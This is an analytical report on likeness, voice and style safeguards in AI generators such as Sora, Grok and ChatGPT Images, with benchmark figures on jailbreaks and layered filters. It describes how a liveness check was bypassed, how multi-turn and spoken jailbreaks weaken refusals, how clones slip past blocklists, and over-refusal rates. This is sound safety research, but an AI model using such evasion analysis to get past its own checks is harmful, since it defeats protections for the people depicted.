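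OpenAI later relaxed the app's rule on photographs. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from pictures of family and friends after declaring that everyone shown had consented. A user can make that declaration falsely, just as they can falsely tick the consent box that Consumer Reports found at four voice-cloning companies. OpenAI partly offset this weakness by applying stricter content rules to these videos than to videos of people who had enrolled.

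| Product and date | Real people it was meant to depict | How someone could stay out |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E series | No public figures | Public figures did not have to do anything |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Adult public figures, and adults in uploaded photographs | Public figures could opt out |
| Sora app, September 2025 | Only people who had enrolled | Nobody had to do anything |
| Sora app, March 2026 | People who had enrolled, and people in uploaded photographs | Public figures did not have to do anything; others depended on the uploader's honesty |

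OpenAI was therefore running a blocklist for still images and an allowlist for video at the same time. OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that, without safeguards, greater realism could make deepfakes (fake but convincing pictures of real people) more persuasive. It doesn't mention the opt-out list. Its test results group compromising pictures of real people with religious satire, jailbreaks and other miscellaneous cases, so outsiders can't tell how well the safeguards protect people's likenesses.

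### How Sora's consent system worked

"Our goal is to place you in control of your likeness," the company wrote in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). The process had five steps:

1. The user filmed their face while looking left, right, up and down, and read a few numbers aloud. This took about 30 seconds, according to a user's account in zeroth-tech's *Pandora's box has been OpenAIed* (2025).
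2. The app ran a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. It used the same recording to verify the user's identity and to generate their likeness.
3. The user decided who else could put them in a video. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the choices for the pets and invented characters that OpenAI added later: only the owner, people the owner approves, mutual followers, or everyone.
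4. When someone requested a video, Sora checked the prompt for forbidden content. It then checked the finished frames and a transcript of the sound.
5. The person depicted could see every video that used their likeness, including other users' drafts, and could delete it. They could also withdraw permission at any time.

Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) observed that OpenAI gave people tight control over their own identity but left copyright holders to ask for removals. But deleting a video from Sora did not delete copies already downloaded. According to a statement published in Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*, ordinary people have no practical way to find or challenge misuse of their likeness on the rest of the internet.

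Sora's enrolment check was the first part to fail. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, told TIME that it had got past the check within 24 hours. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the company's researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI didn't deny this, but said that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system". Reality Defender's chief executive thought that "any smart 10th grader" could work out which tools to use. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but voice-cloning services that ask for a spoken statement have the same weakness, because they also have to infer from a recording that a living person has agreed.

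During Sora 2's invitation-only launch, users generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. Cranston alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and talent agencies on better safeguards. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to remove fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. Dead people can't sit for a face scan, so a system based on live consent needs a separate rule for them.

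Opinions of the restrictions differed widely. The consumer group Public Citizen accused OpenAI of "reckless disregard" for product safety and people's rights to their names and likenesses. An early commentary, *Sora and the big bright screen slop machine*, found that by all reports OpenAI was successfully keeping out real people who had not consented, and was "if anything being overly cautious". Cranston's case shows that the block was incomplete. A week after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* described users who struggled to generate anything without a violation error, although much of the dispute concerned copyrighted characters.

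OpenAI's published measurements concern the content of the videos. The company collected thousands of prompts from people who had tried to break its rules, gave them to a version of the video model that attempts every request, and ran the results through Sora's safety checks. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the checks blocked 98.4% of the unsafe items and let through 97.6% of the harmless ones. For sexual content without a likeness, they blocked 96.04% of the unsafe items and let through 96.2% of the harmless ones.

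The checks therefore missed 1.6% of unsafe items with a likeness and about 4% of those without. Sora applied extra safeguards to videos of real people, which may explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each category contained, so the figures could be less precise than their decimals suggest. The company also published no figure for how often Sora depicted someone who had never enrolled, as happened with Cranston.

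OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) mentions the criticism over deepfakes, while Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) emphasises how much scarce computing power Sora used. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the consent system had failed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring Sora back.

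### A permitted face in an unwelcome picture

The journalist Katie Notopoulos used Sora's most open setting, which let anyone put her in a video. A stranger then made one in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with large, pregnant bellies, and Notopoulos recognised them as fetish content. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes her account on his blog, thought the problem might be intractable. He argued that people have so many fetishes that it is hard to imagine a classifier protecting someone from all of them.

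Every identity check had worked. Notopoulos was a real user who had enrolled, and her settings gave the stranger permission. The video would probably have passed a check for sexual content too, because showing a pregnant woman in ordinary clothes breaks no rule. It was objectionable because it was one of dozens of similar videos, which a system that examines one video at a time can't detect. OpenAI said it used automation and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and that kind of check could have caught this account.

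People who enrolled could later also limit the content in advance. At first, they had almost no control over what others did with their likeness, and some were shown expressing political views they opposed. OpenAI then let people write their own restrictions, such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary", according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*. But few people would think to forbid videos that show them pregnant. By March 2026 the app offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. That setting covers Notopoulos's case without the user having to mention pregnancy, although a model still has to predict what would embarrass someone.

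The people depicted in the Grok case of early 2026 had not enrolled in anything. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network X. In January the UK communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X after what it called "deeply concerning reports" that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of others and sexualised images of children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which draws on Deutsche Welle and the BBC, gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

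X responded by pointing to its earlier warning that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Punishing users may deter some, but it comes after the picture exists. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok, despite the company's promises to improve. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing news about its own investigation.

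Sora checked whether a person had agreed to appear but couldn't reliably determine what the video was for. Grok failed differently, and a content rule alone would have prevented much of the harm. Software can detect that a realistic picture shows a naked person without identifying them, so a developer can block all such pictures without a list of faces or proof of consent.

On 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act began to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026) describes the ban as a prohibition on AI-generated sexual and intimate content without consent, and on child sexual abuse material. According to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers realistic images, videos and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or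 show the person in sexually explicit activities. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law defines consent much more narrowly than Sora does. It requires explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation", so general permission for anyone to use a likeness would not be enough for an intimate video. But the pregnancy video of Notopoulos probably falls outside the ban if it showed neither nudity nor sexual activity.

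The ban also requires providers to include adequate technical safeguards against such material in any system they put on the EU market. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. This requirement can influence a company that wants to do business in Europe, but many nudification sites exist only to make the banned material. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

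### How researchers measure style

Engineers can train and test face and voice checks on labelled pairs, because two photos or recordings are either of the same person or they aren't. Whether a picture is in a particular artist's style has no such definite answer. An artist's work may change completely between the ages of 20 and 60, pupils and assistants may paint much as the artist does, and a picture can borrow one painter's colours and another's brushwork. A company could collect everything an artist has published and still not know how much resemblance to allow in a new picture. Copyright law gives little guidance, because it generally protects particular works and leaves styles free for others to use.

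Researchers can nevertheless put a number on similarity of style. An older method comes from style transfer, in which software repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. A neural network trained to recognise objects first examines the picture, and each of its internal features responds more or less strongly at each position. If Fᵢₖ is the response of feature i at position k, the method computes

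Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

for every pair of features i and j. The resulting table of numbers, called a Gram matrix, records which features tend to occur together. Adding up over all positions discards the information about where they occur, and with it much of what the picture shows.

Suppose one feature responds to thick outlines and another to pale colour, and a picture has four positions. If both features have the responses (1, 0, 1, 0), outlines and pale colour coincide twice and G₁₂ is 2. Shifting both by one position, to (0, 1, 0, 1), changes the layout but leaves G₁₂ at 2. If only the pale colour shifts, the two never coincide and G₁₂ falls to 0. Two pictures count as similar in style if their matrices are similar. This works well for texture and colour, but it captures little of how an artist draws a face or composes a scene.

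The newer approach resembles speaker verification. Researchers train a network to give pictures with the same style label, often the artist's name, similar embeddings and pictures with different labels dissimilar ones. They can then compare these embeddings by cosine similarity, as with voices. To test the network, they can check whether the works it places closest to a painting in a large collection are by the same artist. To test an image generator, they can compare its output with an artist's known works.

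The labels are the weak point because they identify the artist without separating style from subject. If a painter produced hundreds of pictures of water lilies, the network can learn to recognise water lilies instead of the painter's style. It might then score a photograph of a pond too high and a picture of a car in the painter's style too low. Researchers can reduce the problem by training on many subjects for each artist, but some artists painted few subjects, and for some of them the subject is part of the style.

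Even with a good measure, the developer would still have to choose a threshold, and would not have the clear-cut false matches that guide that choice for voices. A high score could mean that the model copied a living illustrator, or that both drew on the same older tradition. A filter that blocked thousands of artists would also have the problem that voice-cloning services have with long blocklists, and it would probably be worse, because artists influence one another more than speakers do.

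### Blocking the artist's name

OpenAI restricts the request instead. When it released ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025, it acknowledged that prompts with some artists' names produced pictures resembling their work, and that this had worried artists. It took what it called a conservative approach and added a refusal for requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model learned this refusal in training or a filter enforces it. Developers can also try to erase a style from the weights, but that has its own difficulties and isn't needed while the company controls every request.

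A rule based on names is simple to explain and doesn't require measuring style, but it leaves large gaps. In the new generator's first days, users made many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and even a *Lord of the Rings* trailer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI blocked the names of artists but allowed the styles of studios, to leave room for creative work by fans.

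The exception makes some sense, because many people contribute to a studio's films and no single one of them owns the look. But audiences closely associate Ghibli's style with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is still alive. A user can ask for "Ghibli" and get much the same picture as by asking for "Miyazaki", without naming a living artist. ChatGPT also sometimes refused requests for Ghibli pictures on copyright grounds, even though OpenAI's policy seemed to allow them.

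Users can also leave out an illustrator's name and ask for soft watercolours, round faces and overgrown gardens, just as they can describe an actor's voice without naming the actor. The rule protects artists best when naming them is the only convenient way to ask for their style.

The word "living" causes further difficulties. Someone has to keep track of which artists have died, and a painter's style loses its protection when the painter dies, whatever the heirs want. Living artists may also want to use the model to make pictures in their own style. Sora let people verify their identity and permit the use of their faces, but OpenAI describes no equivalent for artists, so the refusal applies even to the artists it is meant to protect.

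Music raises the same problem and can involve voices too. Sora could generate music for its videos, and OpenAI said its systems detected and stopped prompts that tried to imitate living artists or existing works. It also accepted removal requests from creators. Sora scanned transcripts of generated speech for other violations, but a transcript of a song does not show the tune or who is singing.

A developer can use software to compare a generated song's melody with existing recordings and its singer's voice with a speaker embedding, though singing may be harder to match than speech. Neither comparison would catch a song that copies a band's harmonies, rhythms and production but has a new melody and an unfamiliar voice. To restrict songs like that, developers have the same options as they do with images. They can block the band's name and miss prompts that describe its sound, or set a similarity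 threshold and risk blocking other musicians in the same genre.

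## Which approach holds up better against jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a system produce what its rules forbid. A user who wants a forbidden voice from a service like ChatGPT faces a different problem if the service relies on refusals than if it checks its output.

A refusal depends on how the model interprets the request. The user can change the wording, the language, the stated purpose or the course of the conversation while still asking for the same sound. People can phrase almost any request in thousands of ways, and refusal training covers a small sample of them.

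A preset check compares the finished speech with the preset voice, regardless of the request. A jailbreak that gets the model to attempt an imitation therefore also has to produce speech that passes the check as the preset voice but sounds like someone else to a listener. These aims conflict because a change that makes the speech sound more like the other person will usually make it less like the preset.

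### How much room does a preset check leave?

The conflict is only as strong as the check is strict. Let c be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the preset voice and of the person the user wants to imitate, and let t be the check's threshold. If t is above c, speech that passes the check can have a similarity to that person of at most

ct + √((1 − c²)(1 − t²))

For two unrelated voices, c might be 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 then allows a similarity of up to 0.91, so in principle one recording could match both people well. The limit falls to 0.68 at a threshold of 0.8, and to 0.52 at 0.9. These limits follow from geometry alone, and a real speech model may stay far below them because many embeddings don't correspond to any voice it can produce.

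The check is less reliable on short clips, because their embeddings vary more and the developer has to lower the threshold to avoid false alarms. A phrase of two or three words may end before the check triggers.

The formula also assumes that people hear voices the way the software measures them. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested this by asking 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. The listeners gave 124,876 judgements on 9,800 pairs of recordings. The recordings were based on the voices of 100 public figures and averaged 11.6 seconds. Some pairs included a morph, a synthetic blend of two people's voices.

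| Pair of recordings | Answers of "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two different real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two people of similar age, accent group and the same gender | 26% |
| A real recording and a morph of that person with someone else | 38% |

Listeners judged a voice clone and its source to be different people 41% of the time, but they also misjudged two real recordings of the same person 31% of the time. Most of the 41% therefore reflects how hard it is to match voices, especially since listeners did not recognise the speaker in 78% of the trials.

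Tang and Groh also compared the listeners with eleven speech models. The best model's similarity scores explained 61% of the variation in listeners' judgments that was not due to chance differences between listeners. It agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73%. Listeners accepted high-scoring synthetic voices less often than the results for real recordings would predict. A preset check could therefore pass some speech that no longer sounds like the actor.

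An impersonator needs more than that, because listeners have to hear a specific other person. The morphs come closest to testing this, but Tang and Groh compared each morph with only one of its two speakers, so their results can't show how often software would match a morph to one speaker while people heard the other.

Impressions are a more specific gap. According to *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), common speaker embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. A model that copied a politician's pauses and emphasis in the preset's timbre might therefore pass. Listeners could recognise the impression without believing the politician was speaking, so this gap probably matters more for parody than for fraud.

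### How well do refusals survive spoken requests?

OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, low-quality input audio and interruptions, even accidental ones, weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour. It gave no rates, and it listed the problem among those for which its countermeasures were "nascent or still in development".

A later benchmark, *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models in five languages with 3,414 harmful or stereotyped requests. In about a quarter of them, volunteers spoke the harmful part and typed a follow-up question. Depending on the model, 10% to 44% of the answers to these requests were harmful or borderline, and speech was the riskiest kind of input overall.

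Adding silence or background noise to a typed request made most of the open models less safe. This fits OpenAI's observation and suggests that audio can weaken a refusal even when it carries no information.

The commercial models did much better and gave fully harmful answers in at most 3.1% of cases across all request types. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Across all models, harmful answers were about twice as common in the other four languages as in English (10.0% against 5.1%).

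*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, by Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), also found that models were less safe with spoken requests. The researchers gave two open models 1,400 unsafe requests in a single synthetic voice. Of the requests it understood, Phi-4 refused 50% and gave harmful or risky answers to 10%. Qwen2-Audio refused 46% and gave such answers to 11%. Most of the other answers were harmless but weren't refusals. By their measure, safety was 22% worse in speech than in text for Phi-4 and 31% worse for Qwen2-Audio.

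*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such loss for plain harmful requests. The open models tested and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of these requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in text and 92.1% in clear speech.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Phi-4, Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's speech-understanding model Voxtral did worst in the other two studies, and Wang and colleagues tested none of them. Qwen3-Omni did fairly well in both *VoxSafeBench* and *RedVox*. *RedVox* also counts agreement with a stereotype as a failure, and models are less likely to refuse requests for such agreement. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the field, where studies differ in their models, prompts, criteria and the number of attempts they allow.

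Wang and colleagues found that spreading jailbreak attempts over several turns of conversation weakened refusals far more than switching from text to speech. In these longer conversations, most models refused fewer than 15% of written requests. They resisted spoken requests somewhat better, apparently because they gave shorter answers to them.

The models often recognised jailbreaks that they failed to refuse. When asked, Gemini-3-Flash labelled 78.4% of the written English jailbreaks as unsafe, but it refused only 17.4%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar gap for spoken requests to assistants that share the user's view through a camera. Gemini-3-flash-preview understood 70.7% of the harmful requests but answered half. Better recognition of imitation requests would therefore not be enough to make refusals reliable.

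A refusal may also need to depend on who is speaking, for instance if users are allowed to clone only their own voice. Wang and colleagues tested a related ability with requests suitable for an adult but not a child, such as how to use a power drill. When a child's voice asked, GPT-4o-Audio never took the speaker's age into account, and Gemini-3-Pro did so in 39.5% of cases. A text model given the same words and a note that the speaker was a child responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked directly but often failed to act on them.

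### When the impersonator's aims agree

Voice logins and consent checks also compare voices, but they don't create the conflict that protects a preset check. A fraudster who clones a bank customer's voice wants both the software and any listener to identify it as the customer's, so a better clone helps with both.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, by Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), shows how much this matters. The researchers cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They then compared the clones with the real voices using ECAPA, the embedding network used in several earlier tests, at a threshold meant to accept only one stranger in 10,000.

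The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many clones a blocklist would miss if it used the same network and threshold.

| Cloning system | Average similarity to the real speaker | Accepted as the real speaker | Missed by a blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 (text to speech) | 0.679 | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-SoVITS (text to speech) | 0.598 | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 0.558 | 43.1% | 56.9% |

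A preset check at this threshold should stop nearly all of these clones, because a good clone of a stranger resembles the preset about as little as the stranger does. The same comparison can therefore work well as a preset check even if it works poorly for logins and lets some clones through as a blocklist.

Synthetic speech also makes voice comparison less reliable. *InterBias-SV* (2026) averages the equal error rates of 12 embedding networks, meaning their error rates at the threshold where they wrongly accept and wrongly reject voices equally often. The average was 23.9% on real speech and 31.1% to 53.0% in tests involving text-to-speech systems, compared with 50% for guessing.

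Voice conversion, which changes the speaker in an existing recording, had less consistent effects. The error rate was 22.5% with one program, slightly lower than the 24.1% for real speech in that test, and 35.7% with another. A preset check can avoid part of this problem by using the model's own synthetic speech as its reference instead of real speech.

A login or consent check can add a detector for fake speech. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the systems it had trained on. Background noise raised the rate to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training data lowered it to 2.55%. On a set of 326 real and synthetic clips that included speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate was 24.84%. This weakness is harder to fix, because new cloning systems keep appearing and the developer can't train on them in advance. A preset check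 doesn't need such a detector, because all the speech it examines is synthetic.

### Why a blocklist gains less

To get past a blocklist, speech has to sound like a protected person to listeners but not to the software. These aims conflict too, but the speech can resemble the person right up to the software's similarity threshold, and it doesn't have to match any other voice.

A longer list also helps the impersonator, because it forces the developer to raise the threshold. With a preset check, however, raising the threshold makes impersonation harder, as the formula shows.

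If distortion makes a voice harder to recognise, a preset check will tend to block it, while a blocklist will tend to let it through. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* found that under extreme noise, every model it tested classified a recording and its clean original as different speakers. Changing the balance of high and low frequencies also shifted most models' error rates.

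*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) contains the closest test of a filter for protected voices. Part of its benchmark combines a sensitive voice, such as a child's or a celebrity's, with harmful words, and a filter has to get both right. The paper's own filter, which analyses the sound with a speaker-embedding network and the transcript with a language model, was right in 83.2% of cases. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, both instructed to act as filters, were right in 35.7% and 28.9%. These general-purpose models often recognised the harmful words but missed the voice.

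These results show why a transcript-only filter can't enforce a rule about voices, but they probably overstate AudioGuard's advantage. Kang and colleagues designed both AudioGuard and the benchmark, and kept only examples that ordinary transcript filters had failed to flag. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by voice, and similar training may have lowered GPT-Audio's score. The 83.2% accuracy also combines children's and celebrities' voices, so accuracy for celebrities alone could be higher or lower.

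### What an output check cannot control

An output check covers only the audio that leaves the model. A user can record a reply in the preset voice and later change the speaker with voice-conversion software, which the developer cannot detect during the conversation. The conversion software does the impersonation, and it could do the same with a recording of the user's own voice. The preset check doesn't protect the victim in this case, but it still keeps the developer's model from imitating anyone.

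Hard constraints lose their advantage over trained refusals when a model's weights are public, because users can delete the output check or retrain the model to stop refusing. Leaving the encoder out of the release still offers some protection.

### Why style gains least

The argument depends on having a short list of permitted outputs, and an image generator can't have one for styles. A rule that blocks prompts naming living artists has the same weakness as a refusal, because it checks only the request. A style classifier would have to work from a list of blocked styles, and there is no agreed way to measure how closely an image resembles a style.

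Partial success is also more useful to someone copying a style than to someone cloning a voice. A voice halfway between a preset actor and a politician is unlikely to fool the politician's family, but a picture that only partly matches an illustrator's style may be exactly what the user wanted, and it could still compete with the illustrator's work. To prevent this, the developer would have to block pictures with a much weaker resemblance than it would for voices, including many made by people who had never heard of the illustrator.

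### The missing comparison

None of these refusal benchmarks measures whether a jailbreak can get a model to imitate a particular person's voice, because they grade only the content of the answers. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4o's speaker-identification refusals and its voice classifier cover different tasks. OpenAI doesn't describe either test as including deliberate attempts at evasion, such as speech designed to pass as the preset voice.

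The advantage of a preset check therefore has to be inferred. The long conversations that weakened refusals in *VoxSafeBench* should have no direct effect on a classifier that never receives the words. Users of a hosted service also can't adjust the sound directly, only ask the model to change it, and in GPT-4o's case a failed attempt ends the conversation. A strict preset check probably resists jailbreaks better than a refusal does, but the size of the difference is unknown.

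To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could make the same impersonation attempts on one model twice, once with only its trained refusals and once with only the preset check. Listeners who knew the targets would then say who they heard. The most informative result would be how often they named the target in speech that the check had passed.

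## How much protection does each layer add when they are combined?

OpenAI has published results close to such a comparison, but for pictures instead of voices. The safety documents for ChatGPT's image generator show how much forbidden material gets through with different layers of protection. The figures cover everything OpenAI forbids, including gore, sexual content and instructions for crimes, so they don't measure the protection of people's identities alone. The 2025 results also group filters on the prompt and checks on the finished picture together as "system mitigations".

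### Adding refusals to filters

In March 2025, OpenAI's safeguards could stop an image request at three points. ChatGPT's chat model read the request and could decline to call the image generator, which is a trained refusal. If the model went ahead, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded images. After generation, more classifiers checked the result, along with a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on its content rules. OpenAI measured the system with and without the chat model's refusals to show how much they added to the hard constraints.

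The tests used three sets of prompts. Outside red teamers had produced thousands of conversations while trying to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic ones to probe each part of its rules. It also used text prompts meant to reflect real use.

| Test prompts | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, filters and refusals | Over-refusals, filters only | Over-refusals, filters and refusals |
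|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red teamers' prompts, refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe results that the filters let through, but more than doubled the over-refusals. The chat model refused about 9% of the acceptable requests that the filters would have allowed. On the synthetic conversations, it prevented less unsafe output and refused acceptable requests at nearly as high a rate.

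On realistic prompts, refusals made little difference in either direction, possibly because an ordinary prompt that happens to lead to a forbidden picture may contain no sign that the model should refuse it. These prompts also produced more unsafe results than the red teamers' prompts did, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. OpenAI chose the realistic prompts from across its safety categories, so they are probably more sensitive than the average request.

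The effect also varied by subject. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, refusals cut unsafe results on the red teamers' prompts from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic pictures, unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allowed violence in art and fiction but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in some contexts, and it said this boundary was challenging to draw. A rule that depends so much on context gives the chat model more opportunities both to catch what the filters miss and to refuse something harmless.

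Part of the cost comes from combining layers at all. A forbidden picture gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to block an acceptable one. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of forbidden pictures and wrongly block 5% of acceptable ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of the forbidden pictures and wrongly block

1 − (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 9.8%

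of the acceptable ones. A developer could instead make a single filter stricter, but OpenAI's results don't show whether that would have reduced unsafe results to 2.9% at a lower cost.

The tests may also overstate the benefit of refusals because OpenAI replayed old conversations. The red teamer in a recording can't reword a request after a new refusal, as a real user would.

### Do two filters miss the same pictures?

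These results describe an image generator that OpenAI has since replaced several times. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, is more informative because it separates the prompt layer from the image layer. It also compares instant mode, which produces the picture directly, with thinking mode, which first reasons about the request and can search the web. OpenAI trained thinking mode in safe completions, so it tends to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture.

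OpenAI calls the first filtering step "upstream refusals", but a separate classifier makes the decision, so this step is a hard constraint rather than a trained refusal. The trained behaviour in this test is thinking mode's tendency to change the picture.

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and generated 3,112 images with instant mode. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again, for a total of 6,944 images. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image broke the rules. For every violating image, OpenAI then recorded whether each layer would have caught it on its own. It published totals for each layer, and the overlaps in this table are derived from those totals.

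| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9% of violating images) | 58 (12.5% of violating images) |

How much a second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same images as the first. In instant mode, the prompt layer missed 156 of the 685 violating images, and the image layer missed 87. With complete overlap, the prompt layer would have added nothing, and all 87 would have got through. If the errors were independent, the share missed by both would have been the product of the two miss rates:

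(156 / 685) × (87 / 685) ≈ 2.9%

That is about 20 images, and 27 actually got past both layers. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives

(242 / 464) × (107 / 464) ≈ 12.0%

or about 56 images, against 58 observed.

The two layers were therefore close to independent. The seven extra images in instant mode are weak evidence that the layers tend to fail in the same cases, since chance would produce a discrepancy that large about one time in 20. The two extra images in thinking mode could easily be due to chance.

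The combination does better than one might expect from two layers that enforce the same rules, probably because they examine different evidence. A harmless-looking prompt can produce a forbidden picture if the image model adds a detail the user didn't mention, and only the image layer can detect that detail. In other cases, the evidence is in the prompt. A realistic image of two politicians shaking hands looks innocent, but the prompt may say that the meeting never happened and that the user wants people to believe it did.

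### Why safe completion changed the final result so little

Training reduced the share of violating images by 70%, from 22.0% to 6.7%. But the share that got past both filters hardly changed, at 27 of 3,112 in instant mode and 58 of 6,944 in thinking mode. The next table shows the violating images that would have reached users with fewer layers in place, as a share of all images generated.

| Filters in use | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Reduction in thinking mode |
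|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% | 45% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% | 4% |

Thinking mode would have been much safer than instant mode with no filters and noticeably safer with one, but almost all of that advantage disappeared with both filters running. If the filters had missed 3.9% of violating images in both modes, about 18 would have got through in thinking mode, instead of 58.

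The most likely explanation is that training and filters mostly stop the same requests. At its measured rate, thinking mode would have produced about 208 violating images in 3,112 attempts, and 26 of them would have passed both filters. Instant mode produced 685, and 27 passed. If the 208 were roughly the same images in both modes, only one of the 27 that passed in instant mode would have come from the other 477, which the training prevents. The training would then have removed the obvious violations, which the filters stop anyway, and left the ones that are difficult to detect.

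A mix of easy and difficult images could also explain the small excess of joint misses in instant mode. If both filters do worse on difficult images, their misses will coincide somewhat more often overall, even if they err independently on images of similar difficulty.

Another possible explanation is that thinking mode can make a forbidden request look more innocent by expanding a short prompt into a detailed plan. This would fit the detection rates, which fell from 77.2% to 47.8% for the prompt layer but only from 87.3% to 76.9% for the image layer. But difficult requests could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI doesn't report a test that would distinguish between these two explanations.

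Grading errors may also contribute. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of the acceptable images as violations, and the filters correctly let them all through, these errors would account for about 32 of the 58 failures in thinking mode and 12 of the 27 in instant mode. The filters would still have missed about 6% of the real violations in thinking mode and about 2% in instant mode, so grading errors of this size would not explain the whole difference.

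The final shares may also differ more than they appear to, because they are based on only 85 images. The true difference between the modes could be about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, so thinking mode may let through only half as much as instant mode. The evidence that filters do worse on thinking mode's violations is much stronger, since there were 58 failures and only 18 were expected.

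Safe completion also gives more people a picture they can use, which the final shares don't measure. In instant mode, most people whose request breaks the rules get a blocked image, whereas in thinking mode they more often get an acceptable one. OpenAI's summary measure, the share of attempts with a safe outcome, counts both results equally. It is 99.1% for instant mode and 99.2% for thinking mode, but a system that blocked every image would score 100%. Unlike the 2025 results, the Images 2.0 results don't include a measure of over-refusal, so it is unknown how many acceptable requests were refused to reach these scores.

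### ChatGPT Images 2.5

In September 2026 OpenAI tested two versions of its next model, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. It had also added a check that analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together to detect malicious edits. This matters for private individuals, whose photographs users usually have to upload. A malicious edit is easier to detect from an ordinary portrait and an instruction to remove the person's clothes than from the portrait alone.

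The results cover the complete system and don't separate the layers. The last column, "Other", includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people.

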